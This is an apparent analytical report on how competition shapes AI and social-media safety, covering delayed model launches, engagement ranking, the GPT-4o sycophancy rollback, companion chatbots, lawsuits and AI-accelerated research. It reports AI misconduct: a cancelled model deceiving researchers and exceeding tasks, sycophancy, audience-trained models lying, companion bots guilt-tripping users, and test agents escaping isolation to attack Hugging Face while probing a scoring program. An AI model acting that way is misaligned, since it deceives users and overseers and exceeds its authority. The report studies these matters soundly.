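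A longer Gemini report appeared in late June. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust in an open letter (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it. Google had called the March version a preview, and a company can delay its reporting duty by choosing when a preview becomes a release. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute had been among the testers.

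The late card is not evidence that Google skipped any tests. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* argued that companies may not be carrying out even basic ones, but outsiders could not check this and had to take Google's word for three weeks. Bankston and Sandra Wachter, of the Oxford Internet Institute, blamed the rush to dominate the market. That is plausible, but a company may also publish late because it would rather disclose less, even if it had no rivals.

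Earlier that year, OpenAI had published the card for its research tool Deep Research weeks after launching it. It then published no card for GPT-4.1, arguing that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks.

### Models that companies held back in 2026

Several leading companies delayed or restricted a model in 2026, although the simple race model predicts that companies take almost no precautions when they are so close to their competitors. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He traced the change to Anthropic's Mythos models.

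Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software, to let them repair their systems first. The company said it did not plan to put the Preview on general sale but hoped to sell models of similar ability once it had better safeguards. By November it was selling Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 mainly to verified organisations.

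OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations received the rest of the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days.

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but never released it. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The New York Times reported that the model did not meet safety standards (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

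Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports a milder explanation from OpenAI, that the cancelled model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within its authority and at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. By then it had paused training of its most capable models and resumed it with their internet access cut off. Anthropic's listing may have influenced the release date, but no public evidence shows that it did.

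Google restricted access for the shortest time. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and started with cybersecurity partners, limiting their access to approved teams, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google kept testing the model during this period, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, though free users still had to wait. Google had said from the start that paying customers would come first, so the staged launch looks planned. It also let Google show the model publicly two weeks before most customers could try it.

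Meta's delay was longer but is harder to check. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a post on 15 September that Meta had put off shipping Muse for "several months" to work on safety and security (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా*, 2026). He contrasted this with companies that call on everyone to slow down before doing so themselves. The post gives no original launch date or findings from the extra work. Meta had Muse models in its products by December.

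A company's stated reason for a delay can be true and still suit its business. Siegler lists sceptical explanations for the caution of 2026: the leading companies may want to keep newcomers out, control their spending before going public, or hide a shortage of computing capacity. A company with a shortage would lose less revenue by restricting a model, since it could not have served every customer anyway. OpenAI also had commercial grounds for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, because few businesses would trust their files to an agent that exceeds its authority.

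The cancellation is still the best evidence that a company under pressure can stop a launch. OpenAI gave up an autumn release of a model it expected to be a large improvement on GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic and Google were bringing out new models. But it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. None of these cases shows what a company would do if it had fallen behind and its only way to catch up was a model it was worried about.

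Outsiders cannot count how often companies choose speed or caution. A company has good reason to publicise a delay made for safety, but the public usually learns of a shortened test only if an employee talks.

### Harm traced to haste

The clearest damage from the 2023 launches was to the companies themselves. Google's share price fell, and Microsoft was embarrassed. Some Bing users had upsetting conversations with the chatbot, but nobody has traced a serious injury to its early release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 happened during tests, before any launch.

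One lawsuit links a death to shortened safety testing. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward when he learned of Google's plans for 14 May 2024, and that OpenAI therefore compressed months of safety testing into a week. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death and says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

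If the parents can prove their account of the launch date, they will have unusually direct evidence that a competitor's plans shortened a safety test. Linking the death to the shortened test would require further evidence. The tests that OpenAI squeezed into that week concerned catastrophes such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so even with several more weeks of them, OpenAI might have learned nothing about how the chatbot would treat a distressed teenager over many months.

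## Competition for users' attention

How a chatbot treats its users depends partly on what its makers reward in training and which versions they keep after a trial. Google and Facebook grew rich by using these methods on recommender systems, the learning machines that choose which advertisements, videos or posts each person sees.

### How a feed learns what to show

When someone searches on Google, a model estimates how likely they are to click on each advertisement, and Google multiplies that probability by the price the advertiser offers for a click. An offer of $2 with a 1 percent chance of a click is worth 2 cents. An offer of 50 cents with a 5 percent chance is worth 2.5 cents, so that advertisement normally appears first.

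Facebook and Instagram sell advertisements between posts, so they earn more when people keep scrolling. For each available post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely a user is to like it, react with an emoji or comment. A formula turns these predictions into a score, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Engineers try out changes in A/B tests, where a random group of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. If the new version makes people use the app more, the company usually keeps it.

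Suppose a like counts for 1 point, an emoji for 5 and a substantial comment for 30, as in the formula Facebook adopted in 2018. The other numbers here are invented:

| | Insult aimed at a politician | Guide to mending a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 5% | 12% |
| Chance of an emoji | 4% | 2% |
| Chance of a substantial comment | 3% | 0.5% |
| Engagement score | 1.15 | 0.37 |
| Average rating when users are asked if it was worth their time (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 4.1 |

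The insult wins easily on engagement, mostly because people argue underneath it, but the guide wins on stated satisfaction. A company can combine the two measures by giving satisfaction a weight λ:

score = engagement + λ × satisfaction

The guide moves ahead once λ exceeds (1.15 − 0.37)/(4.1 − 2.4), or about 0.46. The company would then lose some comments, and perhaps some of the time people spend writing and reading them. If it fears that users will leave for a rival, it has a reason to keep λ low.

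Companies also have far more data on clicks than on satisfaction, since few people answer surveys. A short test can mispredict even how much people will use an app. Facebook's analysts reported in 2022 that people who received fewer notifications used the app less at first, but that this drop disappeared over about a year and turned into an increase.

### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour posts that start conversations between friends and relatives. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee, showed Facebook had also been worried about a fall in posting and commenting.

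Facebook's researchers warned that the new formula rewarded outrage, and that publishers and political parties were changing their posts to suit it. One Polish party told them that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative. Data scientists proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts that its system predicted people would reshare widely. Facebook did this for political and health topics, but according to an internal email, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it meant a material loss of interactions. The company said that it was not the cause of the world's divisions and had made other changes to reduce harm.

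The documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed and what its leaders were willing to give up, but weaker evidence of how much the formula changed society, because Facebook introduced it almost everywhere and political anger had other causes. Not every safeguard drove users away. In 2020 Facebook stopped counting the angry emoji in the formula, and the Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence without becoming less active.

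### Experiments with real feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. The engagement ranking showed people more angry posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility, but may have shown people more posts that agreed with them.

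It is less clear whether such feeds change what people think. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the apps, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Related experiments that cut reshares or posts from like-minded sources did not reduce polarisation either.

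Critics pointed out in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency steps against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison may have been unusually mild. Politicians and publishers also have the same reasons to provoke people when only some users' feeds change. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for all users.

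Later researchers used browser extensions to rearrange feeds without a platform's permission. The largest such study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), included 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, most of them saw feeds ordered by one of five alternative rankings, such as one that promoted posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats.

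The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is small, though Stray and colleagues compare it with the gap's average growth of 0.6 points a year over recent decades. An earlier ten-day experiment on X found a change of 2.1 points. The new rankings did not improve well-being, and people reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms.

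Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a less divisive feed does not have to conflict with the platforms' business. But the extension changed all three feeds at once. A company that changed its feed alone might lose more of its users' time to rivals that kept theirs the same, and the experiment could not measure that loss.

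Asking users what they want can produce a feed they prefer, depending on how they are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 percent of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes, and 29 percent preferred the baseline feed. A feed built from a structured form was about as popular as the baseline.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, and ChatGPT began to praise poor ideas, confirm people's doubts and encourage their anger. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

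OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company scores a model's answers on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes the new score, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

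The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the users' response was good.

By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It admitted in its first statement, quoted in the developer forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

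This account describes the same fault that the recommender systems had, a measure of approval that left out the user's longer-term interest. It doesn't mention competitors. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the A/B test were also more likely to return to the flattering version each day, which would have made it attractive to any company that wanted to grow.

The same article has better evidence of competitive pressure, from six months later. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. The newspaper relied on employees who could see the message. The message shows that managers saw competition, safety and daily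 use as related, but not that they removed a particular safeguard as a result.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to please an audience makes it less honest. They gave two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and writing social media posts about the news. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or event, and 20 simulated people, played by another AI model, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to write messages more like the winning ones. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

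The trained models then competed against their untrained versions, and a further AI model looked for falsehoods and other harmful content. These are the results for the second version of the training:

| Task and model | Contests won by the trained model | Falsehoods before training | Falsehoods after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
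| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Both models also used more populist rhetoric and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often.

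The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen. The share of its social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, while Llama's fell by 29 percent on the same task. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, although these results come from different runs.

Winning and lying are less closely linked than the paper's title implies. Qwen's false sales claims increased by 40 percent even though it won almost no extra sales, so some of the dishonesty may be a side effect of training rather than a successful tactic. Unlike real customers, the simulated ones could not return a product or warn others. El and Zou also tested one trained model on people, who preferred its descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, but these participants were not making real purchases.

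The two messages in each training contest also came from the same model. A monopolist that tested two advertisements on its customers could produce the same effect. The experiment is therefore evidence about optimising for approval, which competition may encourage but companies can also do without competitors.

### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a lover or a fictional character, and some people talk to one for hours a day. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped to build. Google's caution did not stop a start-up he co-founded, Character.AI, from offering the public a similar one. Character.AI became the best-known provider of companion chatbots, and in 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed its technology and brought Shazeer back.

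In experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. De Freitas and others also examined how six popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases the chatbot tried to keep them talking, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at a secret. One of the six apps never did this, so such behaviour is not inevitable.

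Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what its chatbots could say. It allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Staff from Meta's legal, policy and engineering departments, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked.

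That April, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Zuckerberg pressed his staff to loosen the limits on Meta's chatbots. Employees recalled him saying that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the employees remembered correctly, fear of losing to a rival directly influenced how the company designed a product that children used. But the remark does not show why anyone wrote the passage about children.

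Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She alleged that Character.AI had designed the product to be addictive and released it without adequate protection for children. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case continue. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. By then, Character.AI had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

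### What courts have decided about minors

Lawsuits about social media have got further. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). The verdict covers one person, and thousands of similar claims are pending.

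The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict children. They have settled several other test cases before trial. In one, two teenagers blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Snap was the last defendant to settle that case, on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. A school district's claim was heading for a federal trial in mid-November, Atkins (2026) writes in *TikTok Backs School District In MDL Trial Witness Fight*.

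New Mexico argued that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. A jury agreed in March and found thousands of violations, with penalties of $375 million. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. He also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month and restricted their use of AI chatbots, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Meta's $25 billion penalty in New Mexico in October concerned privacy and hate speech, not harm to minors.

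On 26 August, during a trial, Meta settled with nearly all the other states, which had accused it of designing features that drive compulsive use and of misleading families about the danger. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion over ten years, of which about $12.7 billion is guaranteed. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives a lower total, probably because it leaves out a separate agreement with Texas. The settlement still needed a court's approval when the parties announced it.

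Under Meta's settlement, teenagers in the participating states will have two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access to their feeds between midnight and 6 am, unless a parent agrees to more. They will be able to choose a feed without personalised recommendations. But Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* points out that Meta can keep such recommendations as the default, along with targeted advertising. Critics quoted in Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) say that infinite scroll also remains. The settlement mostly limits how long teenagers use the system the states complained about, and leaves much of that system unchanged.

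### How much competition adds

A monopolist that lived on advertising would also want people to keep scrolling. Suppose a safer feed makes each remaining user spend a fraction a less time on the app, and a fraction b of users leave for a rival. If income is proportional to time, the share of income lost is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a safer feed lowers income per user by 2 percent (a) and 3 percent of users leave for other apps (b), the company loses 4.9 percent of its income. A monopolist whose users had no other app would lose only 2 percent. In this example competition more than doubles the loss, but the monopolist still has a reason to avoid the safer feed. Competition can also help, because it gives people who dislike a manipulative feed another app to use. In that case b is negative, and the company gains users by improving the feed.

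The profit motive explains Facebook's 2018 formula better than competition does. The company had about two billion users, and TikTok was not yet a serious rival in the United States. By 2025 it was. When a federal judge rejected the government's claim that Meta held a monopoly that year, he found that people who could not use Facebook or Instagram turned first to TikTok and YouTube.

Meta used the same argument in its settlement, saying that if teenagers cannot use one app, "they simply move to another". About $5.3 billion of the settlement money therefore depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and making matching payments. If they do, Meta will cut its own limit to one hour per app and block its feeds from 10 pm to 7 am. Meta told reporters that it had designed the deal to push the rest of the industry to follow, according to the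 Free Speech Center.

The race models support this bargain, in which a company accepts stricter limits once its rivals are bound by them too. Meta also benefits from having its competitors restricted. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its rivals, and warned that such deals bypass public scrutiny. TikTok has since settled with Alabama on terms that she considers fairly weak compared with Meta's. It will pay the state $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it.

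The pressure to hold users' attention depends on how a chatbot earns money. When a customer pays a fixed monthly fee, each extra hour of use adds to the company's computing costs, so the company wants a satisfied subscriber more than a constant user. Advertising makes the extra hours valuable, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Leaving a chatbot is also easier than leaving a social network, because a user's friends don't have to move too. That makes b larger, whether users leave because a chatbot manipulates them or because it refuses to flatter them.

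## Speed inside the companies

A company can take risks with a model before any customer uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI use new models for their own coding and research before selling them, and those models help build the next ones. A company that withholds a new model from both its staff and its customers therefore develops its next models more slowly and also loses sales.

### How one model helps to build the next

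The loop begins when training produces a better model than the one the staff use. Engineers have it write the software that trains and tests models. Researchers ask it for ideas and have it run experiments and analyse the results. It can write practice tasks for its successor and score the answers, and later help test the successor and watch it for misbehaviour. Cheaper training and more experiments lead to a stronger model, the staff switch to it, and the next round can go faster.

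Human review can lapse at each of these steps. METR (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If people spend as many hours reviewing code as before, each line gets an eighth as much review time.

Another model can do some of the code review. Suppose a person catches 80 percent of faults, a reviewing model catches 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they miss 2 percent, while the model alone misses 10 percent, five times as many. If the reviewing model is a copy of the one that wrote the code, it may be prone to the same mistakes and so miss even more.

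Engineers who still check AI-written code may get worse at it. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, and many worried about losing the skill to write and criticise code (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). At that time, they could completely hand over at most a fifth of their work to AI.

When a model scores its successor's answers, the successor also learns the model's errors of judgement. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models could pass on flaws this way, and that these would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

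Putting the checks back takes time, and a simple formula gives the price. Suppose a new model makes research 1 + u times as fast as the old one did. If staff have to wait w weeks before using it, the company loses

w × u/(1 + u) weeks of progress

A six-week wait sets a company back by one week if u = 0.2 and by two weeks if u = 0.5. Even these short delays matter, because the median lead in this industry has lasted only about seven weeks. If every company had to wait, as under some proposed rules, none would lose its place.

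A monopolist would also want faster research, so the loop could start without a rival. But Anthropic gives competition as a reason, telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop.

### Code, research and the staff's own estimates

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This share is a poor measure of research speed, because researchers also have to choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret results.

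METR uses standard economic models to convert code into research. In one of them, a researcher's output is proportional to

(code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and code grows eightfold, output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. METR assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it used to be. If half of the new lines were padding, the factor would be 4^0.5, which is 2.

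Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the estimate could be too high if the models overrate work like their own.

Anthropic's staff gave the most dramatic estimates. In informal polls in October, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by as much (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

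People are poor judges of their own speed. In a controlled trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools made them faster. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust polls. Another reason, from METR's survey of AI use (METR (2026)), is that people with AI take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that would not otherwise have been worth doing.

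A new trial would be more informative than another poll, but trials have become difficult to run. In one of METR's later studies, developers withheld tasks that they might have had to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 without it (METR, 2026). A trial that lacks such tasks will underestimate the benefit of AI.

It is also hard to infer the pace of the whole company from individual productivity. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring, the company said that AI would have to help them roughly ten times as much before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, quotes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and doubts the fourfold gain. By October the reported gain had only tripled, yet METR concluded that progress had about doubled. Either Anthropic overestimated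 how much more AI would have to help, or one of the other numbers is wrong.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the direction. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

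### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has had much closer access to the evidence than other outsiders. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

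The doubling comes mainly from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The benchmarks also favour tasks that a program or another model can grade, so progress on messier work may be slower. And if progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, a return to the normal rate would look like acceleration.

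METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change in pace, and it tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and makes few important contributions alone.

Outsiders who looked only at released models could have missed much of this. METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. thezvi thinks the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress.

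Anthropic had the right to cut confidential material from the public version of METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the data are commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Anthropic's own explanation therefore shows that competition limited the public evidence about risk, though the roadmap argument would hold even for a company that did not care about its own competitive position.

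Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and its team disagreed about parts of the result (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

METR's earlier reviews are a reason to want outside checks. In February, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research mainly by surveying 16 employees, because its models had already mastered most of the company's tests (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

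In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The factor matters because Anthropic treats a dramatic acceleration of research as an early warning that it needs stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the warning line.

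### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this distinction in words, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a condition that researchers can try to measure.

They write A for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing to train an equally good model. C stands for the model's capability, and Ȧ for the speed at which A improves. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. With staff and computing held fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if

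(A's effect on Ȧ) + (C's effect on Ȧ) × (A's effect on C) > 1

The first term is usually well below 1, because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. The product is AI's contribution, in which better algorithms make a more capable model, which then finds further improvements. If the first term were 0.4, the product would have to exceed 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would sustain itself only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made that research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, so the loop does not yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

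This fits with METR's doubling better than it may seem. Since 9 is about 0.6 times 15, a 1 percent increase in research effort would eventually yield models good enough to add another 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5

At that strength, AI would eventually make progress two and a half times as fast, but the company would still have to keep adding people and chips. At a strength of 0.9 the multiple would be 10, and at 1 it would have no limit. Small errors in the estimate therefore matter more as the strength approaches 1.

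The 9 percent figure is uncertain because it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The two studies are also not independent, because Cunningham and one of his co-authors work at METR.

The loop could also weaken. New ideas need testing, and a model that proposes ten times as many experiments does not supply ten times as many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models, with the rest going to experiments. Progress may also come in spurts if AI improves some parts of the work and not others. If training needs two processes whose computing costs add up, overall efficiency is

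1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose A₁ and A₂ start out equal and AI improves only A₂. A can at most double, however good A₂ becomes, and further progress requires improving A₁.

METR saw no sign that Anthropic would face a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new data came in. Anthropic cut the analysis from the public version. One quantity Cunningham and colleagues need is how much computing power companies use to run AI as a researcher, but they found no public data on it.

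They also allow for a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets much better at work with easily checked results, such as making a program run faster, and hardly better at anything else. That could be a problem for safety, because the cost of training is easy to measure, but it is much harder to measure whether a model will behave well in untested situations.

### Test agents that reached outside systems

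In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of its agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

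The recorded causes are that isolation failed and that agents pursued a score beyond the limits of the test. Any role for competition is an inference. A company in a hurry might run larger tests with less supervision, but a complacent company with no rivals might too.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them for internal use only, had broken into three real organisations during tests since April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The tests were misconfigured. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The public does not know whether a deadline contributed to the misconfiguration, so here, too, one can only infer a link with competition.

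OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, after tightening its rules. An internal system exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access (Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026)). The company then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

That second failure may mean that OpenAI resumed risky work too soon, which would fit the theory of a race. It may also mean that capable agents are hard to isolate however long a company takes. OpenAI did stop for 11 days, during which Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and Google announced Argon. That pause counts against the strongest version of the theory, in which no company dares to stop.

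Better isolation and closer monitoring might have prevented these incidents. Longer testing before launch would not have, because the harm occurred during testing.

### Warnings from staff

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the means to control the pace of AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Chief executives can sign such a letter without changing anything at their own companies, so it is better evidence of worry than of willingness to slow down.

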